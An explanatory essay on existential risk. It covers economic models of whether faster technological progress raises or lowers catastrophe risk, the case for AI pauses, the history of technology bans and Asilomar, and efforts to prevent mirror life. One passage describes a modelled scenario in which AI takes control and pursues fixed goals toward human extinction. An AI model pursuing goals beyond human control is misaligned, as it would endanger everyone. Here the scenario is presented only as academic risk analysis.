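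The harms that people repaired were also slow. Lead hurt millions of children, but society kept functioning and scientists had time to study the damage. They could also compare children who had absorbed a lot of lead with children who had absorbed less. Such comparisons are harder when a harm reaches everyone at once, a problem the Consilience Project raises about chemicals that have spread worldwide. A response is still possible, since governments acted on CFCs, which also spread everywhere. But they had thirteen years between the warning and the treaty, and they needed most of that time.

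The scientists and governments also had some luck with the chemistry. Bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine does, and Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that companies could have developed similar products based on bromine. He thought this would probably have caused a global, year-round ozone hole during the 1970s, before chemists knew enough to identify the cause.

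Survivorship bias, the error of judging from survivors alone, is a more basic problem for existential risks. Imagine 1,000 planets whose inhabitants each invent a technology with a 50 per cent chance of killing them all. On about 500 planets, historians will report that their people have survived every danger they created. Any surviving historians would report the same if the chance had been 1 per cent or 99 per cent. No society can find its own extinction in its past, so the absence of extinction is much weaker evidence of safety than the absence of, say, plane crashes.

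Survival may still be some evidence of safety. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of many skilled marksmen and finds that they have all missed. The prisoner could not have observed anything else, but has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose. Similarly, a civilization that has survived many dangers has some reason to think those dangers were smaller than they looked.

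The eighty years without a nuclear war are real evidence about the risk, because most nuclear wars would probably leave survivors, so survivorship bias matters less here. If the chance of nuclear war had been a constant 10 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding it for eighty years would have been only about 0.02 per cent, so the true yearly chance was almost certainly lower. But at 1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding it would have been about 45 per cent. The record therefore fits quite well with a yearly risk of 1 per cent, which would mean a 63 per cent chance of nuclear war over the next century.

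### Whether people now respond faster

Optimists can reply that people now respond faster than the historical record suggests. Doctors first described AIDS in 1981, and scientists took about two years to find the virus that causes it. In January 2020, scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 within weeks of the first reports, and regulators authorized vaccines before the end of the year. Governments also now deal with refrigerants faster. Nearly sixty years passed between the first CFC refrigerators and the peak in CFC production, while HFCs peaked about 33 years after companies began to use them widely.

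Better monitoring has even helped to enforce a ban, in a way that would not have been possible for lead in the 1920s. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising for several years, although no country was supposed to be making it. Scientists used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and by 2019 the emissions had fallen sharply.

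This reply is largely right about what people can do, but they don't always keep doing it. The WMO has warned that the world is losing its ability to track the ozone layer's recovery, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). In November 2026, members of the Montreal Protocol discussed new monitoring stations, especially in the Global South, but could not agree on how to run them. They also have not yet explained why the atmosphere contains more HFC-23, an especially strong greenhouse gas, than countries' reported emissions would suggest.

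A faster response also helps less if the harms arrive faster. CFCs took decades to build up, while COVID-19 reached most of the world within about three months. The vaccines were ready sooner than almost any expert had expected, but about 1.8 million people had already died by the end of 2020, even by the official count. A virus that spread as quickly and killed a much larger share of those it infected could do most of its damage before anyone was vaccinated.

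## Whether faster progress raises or lowers total risk

Past harms are weak evidence about existential risks, so some economists have used mathematical models to study whether faster progress makes an existential catastrophe more or less likely. No model can settle the question, because nobody knows how large the risks are. But the models can show which beliefs support speeding up or slowing down.

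The effect of faster progress on total risk depends largely on where the danger comes from. State risk is danger that lasts as long as the world stays at a given level of technology. For example, while governments keep nuclear missiles ready to launch, there is some chance of nuclear war every year, even if nobody invents anything new. Transition risk is danger that comes from developing or introducing a new technology, such as the risk that the first atomic bomb test would ignite the atmosphere. According to *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Bostrom introduced the distinction in *Superintelligence*, where he called the second kind "step risk", and the philosopher Toby Ord called it "transition risk".

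A reader commenting on Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 draft of the best-known model, compared the problem to walking or running home in the rain. In falling rain, runners stay drier because they spend less time outside. If the raindrops hung motionless, running would not help, because a runner would hit the same drops as a walker. State risk is like falling rain, and transition risk may be more like the motionless drops.

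### Passing through danger quickly

Trammell and Aschenbrenner start with state risk alone. They write δ for the hazard rate, the chance of an existential catastrophe per unit of time, given survival so far. In their simplest model, δ depends only on how advanced technology is. The chance of surviving until time t is then

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ δ(s) ds)

The integral is the area under a graph of the hazard rate over the whole period. If the hazard rate is constant, the integral is the rate multiplied by the number of years. At 0.1 per cent a year, it reaches 1 after 1,000 years, so the chance of survival is exp(−1), or about 37 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe is about 63 per cent. Over 10,000 years, the chance of survival falls to about 0.005 per cent.

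If people stopped at a level of technology with a constant hazard above zero, the total hazard would grow without limit and a catastrophe would eventually be certain. Humanity has a chance of lasting indefinitely only if the hazard falls towards zero quickly enough for the total to stay finite. Suppose the hazard is 0.1 per cent a year for the first century and halves every century after that. The centuries then add 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on to the total, which never exceeds 0.2, so the chance of surviving forever is about 82 per cent.

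At a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, the average wait for a catastrophe is 1,000 years. The argument that a catastrophe will eventually happen is therefore decisive against stopping progress forever, but by itself it gives little reason to reject stopping for ten years.

Faster progress reduces risk by shortening the time people spend at each dangerous level of technology. If the world is 100 years from safety at its present speed and faces a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year until then, the total risk is 9.5 per cent. At twice the speed, reaching safety takes 50 years and the total risk is 4.9 per cent.

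In this simple model, moving faster along the same path can never raise the total risk. If safety lies ahead, people reach it sooner. If it doesn't, a catastrophe is certain unless a permanent increase in speed makes survival possible, as it sometimes may. However, a brief boom that later reverses can raise the total risk, because people face more dangerous technology for a while without reaching safety any sooner.

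Faster progress can also increase danger in the near future while reducing it overall, if the next levels of technology are more dangerous than today's. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that concern for the short term can therefore be a reason to slow down. Many people expect the reverse, since those who call for caution are often the ones who worry about the distant future.

### Why richer societies may buy more safety

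Nothing in the model so far gives us reason to expect the hazard will ever fall. If technology has made the world more dangerous until now, hoping that more of it will make the world safer looks like wishful thinking.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that people pay more for safety as they get richer. A poor worker may accept a dangerous job for slightly better pay when a rich one would refuse it. A society might likewise adopt risky technologies while poor and spend heavily on controlling them once rich. The hazard would then rise at first and fall later, a pattern they call the existential risk Kuznets curve. The economist Simon Kuznets proposed a similar curve for inequality, and others have since applied the idea to pollution, such as sulphur dioxide in rich countries.

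To work out when this would happen, they imagine a planner who makes decisions for the whole world. Let A be the most that people could consume with the technology they have, and x the share of it that they do consume. They give up the rest to make the world safer, for example by banning a risky production method or paying to detect pandemics early. The hazard is

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

where δ̄, α and β are fixed positive numbers. The formula concedes a lot to pessimists, because better technology always increases the hazard if x stays the same. But giving up consumption reduces it, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is greater than α. This means that people could always reduce the danger by keeping their consumption constant and spending everything they gained from progress on safety. If that were impossible, they could avoid catastrophe only by cutting their consumption towards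 nothing.

Whether the planner reduces the hazard quickly enough depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Economists call this rate γ and also use it to measure risk aversion. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so total wellbeing never passes a ceiling. Any γ above 1 creates such a ceiling, so rich people eventually gain little from consuming more, while extinction would still take away all their future wellbeing. The planner then cuts the hazard fast enough to give humanity a chance of surviving indefinitely. If γ is 1 or less, extra consumption stays so valuable that even under the planner's best policy, a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually.

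Most published estimates of γ are above 1, but economists get them by studying how individuals work, save and take ordinary risks. Growiec and Prettner (2025) use the same measure in *The Economics of p(doom)* and warn that it may not describe how humanity would treat the risk of its own extinction.

### What the simulation adds

Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the curve with a simulation that begins in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. Technology grows by 2 per cent a year and γ is 1.5. They set today's hazard at about 0.1 per cent a year, a figure from the economist Nicholas Stern's 2007 work on climate change. In the simulation, the hazard rises until about 2050 and then falls, and the chance of surviving indefinitely from today is about 65 per cent.

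They then suppose that technology leaps forward ten years. This skips ten years of danger and raises the chance of long-run survival by about 0.7 percentage points. But on the same figures, the leap also raises the chance of a catastrophe in the next fifteen years from about 1.7 to 2.1 per cent.

A gain of 0.7 points would be very valuable if humanity might otherwise last for millions of years. But it is small compared with the simulation's initial 35 per cent chance of catastrophe, and leaping forward by ten years would be extremely hard. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a critical guide to Aschenbrenner's earlier model, suggests that persuading people to care more about the future is probably an easier way to reduce existential risk than speeding up growth.

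The simulation provides a strong argument against permanently slow growth, but a much weaker one against a delay of a few years. If growth halved forever and people took the same precautions at each level of technology, they would spend twice as long at each level. This would double the total hazard and reduce the chance of survival from 65 per cent to about 42 per cent.

The simulated safety also requires people to give up more and more of their potential consumption. With the simulation's settings, the share they keep eventually halves about every 58 years. Their consumption still grows by about 0.8 per cent a year, but in the distant future nearly everything the economy could produce goes towards safety. The world now devotes a far smaller share to safety. Ord estimated that it spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk, roughly one dollar in every million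 of world output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates the true effort, partly because it ignores what people give up when governments regulate risky activities. Even so, nobody has yet observed the falling half of the curve for existential risks, so it remains a prediction.

### When safety does not keep up

The argument for speed also assumes that safety measures keep pace with technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show what can happen otherwise with an example in which the hazard is A × x. Technology, A, grows as (1 + t)^k, so a larger k means faster progress, while x falls as (1 + t)^(−2) however fast technology moves.

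If k is one half, the hazard falls to a thousandth of its starting level in 99 years, and humanity has a chance of lasting forever. If k is one and a half, the hazard falls only to a tenth in that time. It still falls every year, but so slowly that the total hazard grows without limit and the chance of long-run survival falls to zero.

*Existential risk and growth deep dive 2* describes an argument by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that developers can split the work of building unsafe AI among many people more easily than the work of building safe AI, and that unsafe AI also benefits more from extra computing power. If he is right, faster growth speeds up the development of unsafe AI more than it speeds up the development of ways to control it. Gabe and Shimi's claim that institutions adapt too slowly to new technology also suggests that faster progress raises risk.

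Faster progress brings some kinds of safety sooner. Advances in biology can speed up vaccine development, and a richer country can afford more hospitals. But treaties take time to negotiate, and some side effects take decades to appear, however quickly engineers work. The more safety depends on processes that progress can't speed up, the stronger the case for slowing down.

### Danger from the inventions themselves

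Faster progress reduces state risk almost by definition, because it shortens the time spent in a dangerous state. Transition risk comes from progress itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model it with a hazard proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ (zeta). Doubling the speed multiplies the hazard by 2^ζ but halves the time the danger lasts.

Imagine a series of inventions that would take 20 years at today's speed, with a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year and a total risk of 2 per cent. If nobody changes safety policy, doubling the speed has these effects:

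| ζ | Yearly hazard at double speed | Years needed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 0.14% | 10 | 1.4% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 10 | 2.0% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 10 | 3.9% |

Faster progress therefore lowers total risk if ζ is below 1, leaves it unchanged if ζ is exactly 1, and raises it if ζ is above 1.

Bostrom's urn of inventions fits the middle row. If each ball has its own chance of being black, people who draw faster reach a black ball sooner but are no more likely to reach one. A value above 1 makes sense if hurrying makes each invention more dangerous, perhaps because engineers start on the next one before they have understood the last. A value below 1 is possible if inventions make each other safer when they arrive together, as they might if a danger and its antidote turned up at the same time.

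If transition risk were the only risk, stopping completely would be safest, because people would never make the most dangerous inventions. But if ζ is 1, making the same inventions at half the speed spreads the same total risk over a longer period. Slowing down would then reduce transition risk only if people used the time to make each step safer or ended up skipping some steps.

Policy can change these results because a sensible planner takes more precautions when technology moves faster and the danger rises. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that once precautions are under way, a brief acceleration can lower total risk even if ζ is well above 1. With the values of β and γ from their simulation, the threshold for ζ rises from 1 to 5.

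That result depends heavily on whether laboratories can share the precautions. Monitoring sewage for new viruses protects against ten risky laboratories for about the same price as one, so running the experiments at the same time saves money. But every laboratory needs its own protective equipment, so running the experiments together saves nothing there. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their formula gives too much weight to precautions that can be shared, so the dividing line of 5 is not a realistic estimate.

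### The safest speed

The real world has both kinds of risk, so going too slowly and going too fast can both be dangerous. In a December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate that minimizes total risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". Below that rate, faster progress makes people both richer and safer. In a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), they add that the safest rate can be finite if hurrying makes development more dangerous. It still stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

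This rules out stopping forever as the safest policy. It doesn't show whether the world is now moving too slowly or too fast, because the safest speed could be above zero but still below today's.

An invented example shows what the answer depends on. Suppose that people have to make the equivalent of 20 years of progress at today's speed. Existing technologies cause a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, and new ones cause a hazard that rises with the square of the speed. At today's speed, the hazard from new technologies is either 0.025 per cent or 0.4 per cent a year:

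| Speed | Years needed | Total risk if new technologies add 0.025% a year | Total risk if new technologies add 0.4% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of today's | 80 | 7.8% | 9.5% |
| Half of today's | 40 | 4.2% | 7.7% |
| Today's | 20 | 2.5% | 9.5% |
| Twice today's | 10 | 2.0% | 15.6% |

Doubling the speed of technological progress is safest when most of the danger comes from existing technologies, while halving it is safest when most of the danger comes from new ones. Reducing it to a quarter is too slow in both cases.

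Nobody has good measurements of how much of the danger comes from existing technology and how much from further progress. One reader discussing Aschenbrenner's draft started from Ord's estimate of roughly a 19 per cent chance that people will cause an existential catastrophe within a century, mostly through AI and unforeseen dangers. The reader thought that if growth stopped, the remaining risk might be between 0.3 and 4 per cent a century.

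Another participant replied that most of the 19 per cent lies in the future, because it comes from technologies that do not exist yet. If today's hazard is 1 per cent a century, mainly because of existing weapons and an unstable climate, halting growth might reduce it only to 0.8 per cent. Both can be right, because research may add little to this year's danger while leading to much greater danger later. People who want to slow AI now believe that the greater danger is close.

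### What a ten-year pause costs

The same arithmetic applies to a temporary pause.

Suppose that the background risk of catastrophe is 0.1 per cent a year, and that a new technology would end this risk but is dangerous itself. If governments delay the technology for ten years, the chance of a catastrophe from another cause during the delay is 1 − exp(−0.01), or about 1 per cent. The delay therefore lowers total risk only if it cuts the technology's own risk by more than about one percentage point, for example from 10 per cent to below about 9 per cent.

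How much risk a pause adds depends on the background risk. If that is 1 per cent a year, a ten-year pause would add about 9.5 percentage points to total risk, and few pauses would be worth it. If it is only 0.3 to 4 per cent a century, as the reader of Aschenbrenner's draft suggested, the same pause would add between 0.03 and 0.4 points.

The effect of a pause also depends on which technologies it covers. If only one technology is paused, researchers can still develop vaccines and air filters, and the background hazard may fall during the pause. A pause in AI would add the full background risk of those years only if AI were what would have made the world safe from nuclear weapons and engineered viruses.

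A good rule is to end a pause once another year of waiting would remove less risk than it adds. Suppose a new technology starts with a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, safety research cuts the remaining risk by a tenth each year, and background dangers add 0.1 percentage points of risk for each year of waiting. The first year removes 1 point of risk and adds 0.1. After about 22 years, the technology's remaining risk is about 1 per cent, so another year would remove only about 0.1 points and the pause should end. The total risk, including the background danger during the pause, is then about 3 per cent instead of 10.

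But if research reduced the risk by only one two-hundredth a year, the first year of a pause would remove 0.05 points of risk and add 0.1, so any pause would raise the total. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* weighs the same two dangers and finds that going ahead despite a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity.

### Whether anyone will buy the safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner attach three caveats to their argument for speed:

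1. It is not an argument against regulation. In their model, faster progress reduces risk largely because it brings forward the day when people regulate dangerous technologies strictly. They mention that Andreessen's manifesto might be read as opposing such limits, and say that their paper gives no support for that.
2. When the danger comes from developing new technologies, faster progress may raise or lower the total risk.
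3. They assume that governments choose the best policy. If governments don't, the benefit of speed may shrink or even reverse.

The philosopher David Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve the best argument that today's dangers are temporary, according to *Summary*, a digest of his paper on the value of reducing existential risk. However, Aschenbrenner's original model made risk depend on consumption, whereas Thorstad thinks the worst risks plausibly come from technological growth. For example, a society could discover how to make a devastating virus without consuming more than it does today.

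*Existential risk and growth deep dive 3* partly defends the original model by arguing that ideas in a research paper become dangerous only when somebody uses them. This is a reasonable argument for nuclear weapons, because building one requires a large industrial effort. It works badly for Nielsen's recipes for ruin, which would be dangerous almost as soon as people could read them.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner have since changed the model so that the hazard depends directly on the level of technology. They believe this resolves Thorstad's objection, and it does. The revised model still relies on the assumption that people can always buy enough safety with the gains from progress. That is plausible for diseases that filters and vaccines can stop, but extra wealth might not help much against a technology with no adequate defence.

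Carl Shulman, who studies existential risk, objected in the comments on *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2* that using the imaginary planner meant "assuming away approximately all of the problem". A planner who cared about the whole world would never have built nuclear arsenals, and would have prepared for a coronavirus pandemic after the SARS outbreak. Real governments take serious risks because they fear their rivals, and getting richer doesn't remove that fear.

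A defender of the model agreed that countries cooperate badly, but thought it mattered more that people neglect future generations. The United States might pay about ten times as much to reduce existential risk if it cared about foreigners as much as its own citizens, and thousands of times as much or more if it cared about future Americans as much as living ones. Shulman replied that caring about the future can also make rivalry worse. When only the United States had nuclear weapons, some scientists recommended attacking first because they feared totalitarian rule might last a very long time.

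The Cold War supports Shulman's argument. The United States and the Soviet Union both became much richer after 1949, yet the number of warheads kept rising until 1986. The number then fell, but treaties and the end of the rivalry explain the fall better than rising incomes do.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner now accept much of this point. They cite *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, in which Shulman and Thornley argue that existing policy is far from the best even by ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They still claim that slowing progress reduces total risk only if policy failures are severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefits of becoming richer sooner.

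*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how such a failure might arise. It replaces the planner with companies competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most mental work as well as people. If the market is large enough, the companies race even though the expected value of winning is negative. In the model, giving each company more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but whether that makes it more or less dangerous depends on the size of the market, so greater wealth does not reliably lead to greater caution.

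Shulman's objection weakens the claim that rich societies will buy safety, but not the simpler argument that getting through a period of dangerous weapons quickly is safer than getting through it slowly. That argument holds even if nobody is in charge, provided that something better comes afterwards.

### Models that recommend more caution

Other researchers use similar mathematics and reach different conclusions about AI. The economist Charles Jones published models of risky technology in 2016 and of AI in 2024. Growiec and Prettner ask how much risk of extinction a planner should accept in exchange for faster growth. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when people alive today should want superintelligence to arrive. Most of their disagreement comes from what they count:

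| Model | Danger without the new technology | Main benefit of going ahead | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | Existing technologies could still end civilization | Reaching safety sooner | Faster progress usually lowers total risk |
| Jones | None | Wealth, and perhaps longer lives | Be cautious, unless AI makes lives much longer |
| Growiec and Prettner | None | Much faster growth | Accept very little risk of extinction |
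| Bostrom | People continue to die of age and disease | Very long lives for people alive today | Develop AI quickly, then pause briefly |

In Jones's 2016 model, each new technology carries a small chance of ending civilization, and standing still is safe. If γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value, is above 1, a social planner develops technology up to a certain level and then stops. In his 2024 model, AI speeds up growth but brings a constant yearly risk of extinction, and the planner chooses how long to run the AI. According to Faster, Please!'s *AI acceleration*, Jones finds that even infinite wealth might not justify the risk.

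This follows from the ceiling on wellbeing. Suppose γ is 2 and people consume ten times the amount at which life is barely worth living. On the economists' usual scale, they already have 90 per cent of the wellbeing that any amount of consumption could give them. Infinite wealth would add only the remaining 10 per cent, so they should refuse it if getting it carried a risk of extinction above 10 per cent. If γ were 1, becoming a hundred times richer would triple their wellbeing, so they could accept a risk of up to two-thirds.

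The assumption that γ is above 1 leads Trammell and Aschenbrenner to favour growth and Jones to favour caution. Their results are compatible because the models compare different things. Jones's planner gives up extra wealth to stay in a safe world, whereas in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model the present world is already dangerous and progress can reduce the danger. Jones's exception for longer lives makes sense because living longer can be worth far more than consuming more.

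Growiec and Prettner consider AI that can do all economically valuable work better than people and takes over the most important decisions. They expect economic growth to rise towards 20 or 30 per cent a year with such AI, compared with 1.75 per cent if people remain in charge. If γ is above 1, the planner in their model accepts very little extinction risk however fast the economy grows, and may give up such AI altogether if nobody can remove the risk. But they assume that people staying in charge carries no existential risk. If they included the danger from nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, AI that protected people from those would look more attractive.

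They also describe a way the Kuznets curve might fail. If AI takes control and its goals become fixed before anyone realizes that growing consumption is dangerous, it might keep increasing consumption and never spend anything on safety. The economy would become extremely rich, but extinction would be inevitable.

In a 2026 paper, Bostrom favours speed for another reason. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure disease and ageing. He compares developing it to a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. Surgeons might improve their methods if the patient waits, but the patient could die first.

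In his simplest calculation, people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence. If superintelligence were developed successfully and people then died only as often as healthy 20-year-olds do now, they could expect about 1,400 years. Developing it therefore increases life expectancy if the risk of it killing everyone is below about 97 per cent, since a 3 per cent chance of 1,400 years averages out to about 40 years. If success added only 20 years, the risk would have to be below 33 per cent.

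The figure of 97 per cent is the point at which average life expectancy breaks even, not a recommendation. Bostrom observes that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. When he allows for this reluctance and for progress in safety research, he finds that some delay is often best, usually less than ten years. The case for going ahead early is stronger if safety research progresses very fast, because a short wait is enough, or very slowly, because even a long wait achieves little.

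He also argues that in many of his scenarios, people should develop a system quickly and then wait months or a few years before using it widely, because researchers can learn most about it once it exists. This is a good argument for keeping the option of a late pause, but for such a pause to work, developers must be able to contain the finished system while they study it and be willing to wait when rivals are closest behind them.

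Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as mostly favouring a rush and calls arguments for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. Even someone who accepts all of Bostrom's figures could reject his conclusion, because the paper counts only people who are already alive. If everyone died in 2030, the loss would also include all the generations who might have lived afterwards. Bostrom acknowledges this limit and points to his 2003 work, which showed that for someone who counts future people, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely.

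## How well societies have held back or redirected particular technologies

Governments have to enforce bans and give inventors reasons to work on different technologies, whereas the planner in an economic model can choose the speed of every technology. Governments have had some success with both bans and incentives. Bans have worked best against technologies that few people wanted, and subsidies helped to make solar power one of the cheapest sources of electricity. But governments have also held back useful technologies, and holding back nuclear power probably led to a great many deaths.

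### Why some bans hold and others fail

Sandberg reviewed attempts to restrict technologies as different as margarine and nuclear weapons, and concluded that none of the bans had been fully effective. Some had little to do with danger. Canada, for example, banned margarine from 1886 until 1949, largely because dairy farmers lobbied against it.

Software is especially hard to ban. In the 1990s the US government limited exports of strong encryption, which it feared would help criminals and foreign enemies. But anyone could copy a program and send it abroad. In 1995 MIT Press published the code of one popular encryption program as a book, because the export rules were looser for books than for software. The government gave up most of the controls in 2000. File sharing likewise survived years of lawsuits from music and film companies. Sandberg thinks file-sharing technology now improves more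 slowly mainly because cheap streaming services compete with it, so a substitute may have slowed it more than the law did.

Governments have tried harder to suppress recreational drugs than almost any other technology. Drug use is still widespread, and criminal chemists have invented new drugs and new ways to make old ones.

Other bans have mostly held. A 1977 treaty prohibits armies from using the weather as a weapon, and nobody has an effective weather weapon. In 1995 governments agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people before any army had used them in battle, although some armies have since developed lasers that dazzle. Most countries condemned or banned human cloning after scientists cloned Dolly the sheep, and no birth of a cloned human has been confirmed.

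Sandberg finds that bans can work under three conditions:

- The technology needs large, expensive and visible equipment, or its use is obvious.
- Few people want it.
- One authority makes the decision and enforces it.

Bans tend to fail when a technology is cheap to develop in places that are hard to monitor, when people have strong reasons to want it, and when many groups are involved. Demand for weather weapons, blinding lasers and cloned babies was low, so these cases are weak evidence of whether governments could stop something that people badly wanted.

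Nuclear weapons are a better test, because many governments have wanted them. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but nine have them today. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan gave up their programmes. Physicists could not keep the basic idea secret, but the factories that produce enriched uranium or plutonium are hard to hide. Even so, Sandberg thinks political pressure did more than law to limit the spread of the bomb.

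Biological weapons don't need such factories. The 1972 treaty that bans them provides for no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history after signing it.

A single authority can control a technology, though this is rare. The Dutch company ASML has a near monopoly on the machines that print the most advanced computer chips, and since 2018 the United States has pressed it to restrict sales to China. Nielsen thinks a competitor might need well over a decade to copy the machines.

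Bans also restrain researchers and companies more than criminals. Researchers usually work openly and want grants, and companies fear lawsuits, so both tend to obey. This supports Kurzweil's warning that a broad ban leaves the expertise to the least responsible people. Sandberg expects that somebody will eventually develop cheap and deadly technologies even if they are illegal. If he is right, bans can only delay the danger from such technologies.

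### Valuable technologies that people left alone

If bans worked only on things that nobody wanted, they would be of little use. The research group AI Impacts therefore looked for cases in which people held back from something valuable. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* discusses three, and AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough estimates of what they were worth:

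| Technology | Estimated value given up | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling the planet on purpose | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Politics, local protests and fear after accidents |
| Infecting volunteers to test COVID-19 vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives in total | Ethics boards did not want to risk approving it |

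Social disapproval was important in all three cases. A drug company that infected volunteers without permission would have risked its standing among doctors and perhaps its survival. Ethics boards and regulators are also likely to be too cautious, because people blame them for approving something that goes wrong but rarely for delaying something good.

Scientists have particular influence over a technology while it is new. For decades most climate scientists avoided research on cooling the planet by putting reflective particles high in the atmosphere. After that taboo broke in 2006, the number of papers on the subject increased more than twentyfold in two years. So a small community can hold back a field for a long time, but its members can change their minds quickly.

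It is less clear that anyone resisted much temptation, because most of the value in the table would have gone to the public. The biggest reason for scepticism, according to AI Impacts, is doubt about who could have captured that value. Pfizer, for example, might not have earned much more by selling its vaccine two months earlier, whereas a company that expected to keep the profits would have fought harder.

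The cases also show that disapproval can slow technologies that would have made the world safer. Faster vaccine trials protect people from pandemics, and nuclear power can replace coal.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

The best-known pause in science began when Paul Berg, a cancer researcher, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a common gut bacterium. The virus caused tumours in rodents, and in 1971 other biologists asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and infected people. Berg postponed the experiment. By 1973 other scientists had found an easy way to move genes between organisms, so many more laboratories could soon do similar work.

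In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that gave bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance and experiments that used DNA from animal viruses. About 140 people, most of them scientists, then met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could resume if precautions matched the danger. Risky experiments would require sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and the most dangerous experiments would have to wait.

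The US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into rules in 1976, then relaxed them over the following years as the work proved safer than feared. The pause did not hold the field back for long. Scientists used bacteria to make human insulin in 1978, and patients could buy it within about five years.

Asilomar succeeded under favourable conditions. Only a few laboratories could do the work, their leaders knew one another, and one agency paid for much of the research in the United States. The scientists also wanted to avoid stricter laws. Their pause is good evidence that researchers can stop for a few months to agree on precautions, but weak evidence that a pause can prevent a catastrophe, because the experiments were probably never as dangerous as they seemed.

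In 2012, researchers who had made bird flu spread more easily between ferrets stopped such experiments for about a year. The US government followed that pause with a series of policies on research that makes viruses more dangerous, as the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* recounts.

### The effort to prevent mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life uses left-handed amino acids and right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. Immune systems and antibiotics often recognize their targets by shape, so it might escape both. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria probably could not infect it either.

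A few scientists used to hope to build a mirror cell. They were curious, and mirror cells might have made mirror molecules for use as medicines, according to Think Global Health. The European Union, the United States and China all funded such projects, some as recently as 2019. But *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* reports that by 2024 many of these researchers had come to believe mirror cells could threaten every form of life on Earth.

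In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and 35 co-authors published a warning in *Science*, *Confronting risks of mirror life*, along with a technical report of about 300 pages. They called for a broad public discussion of the risks and, in the report, for a moratorium on creating mirror bacteria. Some of the co-authors had worked towards mirror life themselves, and they don't believe anyone is now trying to create mirror bacteria, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*.

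Not everyone is convinced of the danger. In BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, the biochemist David Perrin points out that short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animals. He adds that several common antibiotics would still work, because they don't depend on handedness, and that chemists could make mirror versions of others. However, some ordinary bacteria live on simple chemicals that have no handedness, such as carbon dioxide, and their mirror versions could do the same. This weakens an early hope that mirror bacteria would starve because most food has the wrong handedness.

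Nobody can build a mirror bacterium yet. Glickstein (2026) estimates in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that it might become possible in 10 to 30 years. Scientists have made mirror enzymes that copy mirror genetic material, but not a mirror ribosome, the complicated structure cells use to assemble proteins. They also have not built even an ordinary living cell from scratch.

This gives governments time to agree on rules, which they have started to discuss. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* called for clear "red lines". NTI, an American arms control organization, reports that it and a Chinese one jointly declared that such organisms "should never be created". The British government has promised to work on the problem through international talks (GCBR Organization Updates, 2026). Experts have also proposed banning the work under the Biological Weapons Convention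 and limiting how much mirror DNA companies can sell.

Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, argue that any rules on mirror life must be in place before the first successful experiment, because nobody might be able to contain the result. They recommend that the United States work openly with China and promise never to build mirror life, even if it suspects another country is doing so. The usual arms race reasoning is weak here, since a mirror bacterium that escaped would endanger the country that made it as well as its enemies. But a government might still build one if it wrongly believed it could control the bacterium.

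The hardest decision is where research should stop. Sebastian Oehm, who works on mirror proteins and co-wrote a later warning, describes mirror molecules as very useful and not very dangerous, and mirror bacteria as the reverse. That makes the useful work much easier to separate from the dangerous work than it is for most dual-use technologies. The mirror ribosome is a harder case because it could make mirror medicines cheaper to produce but would also remove one of the main obstacles to a mirror cell. Oehm wants research to stop well short of the final step toward a mirror cell, so that someone who goes slightly too far doesn't put the world at risk.

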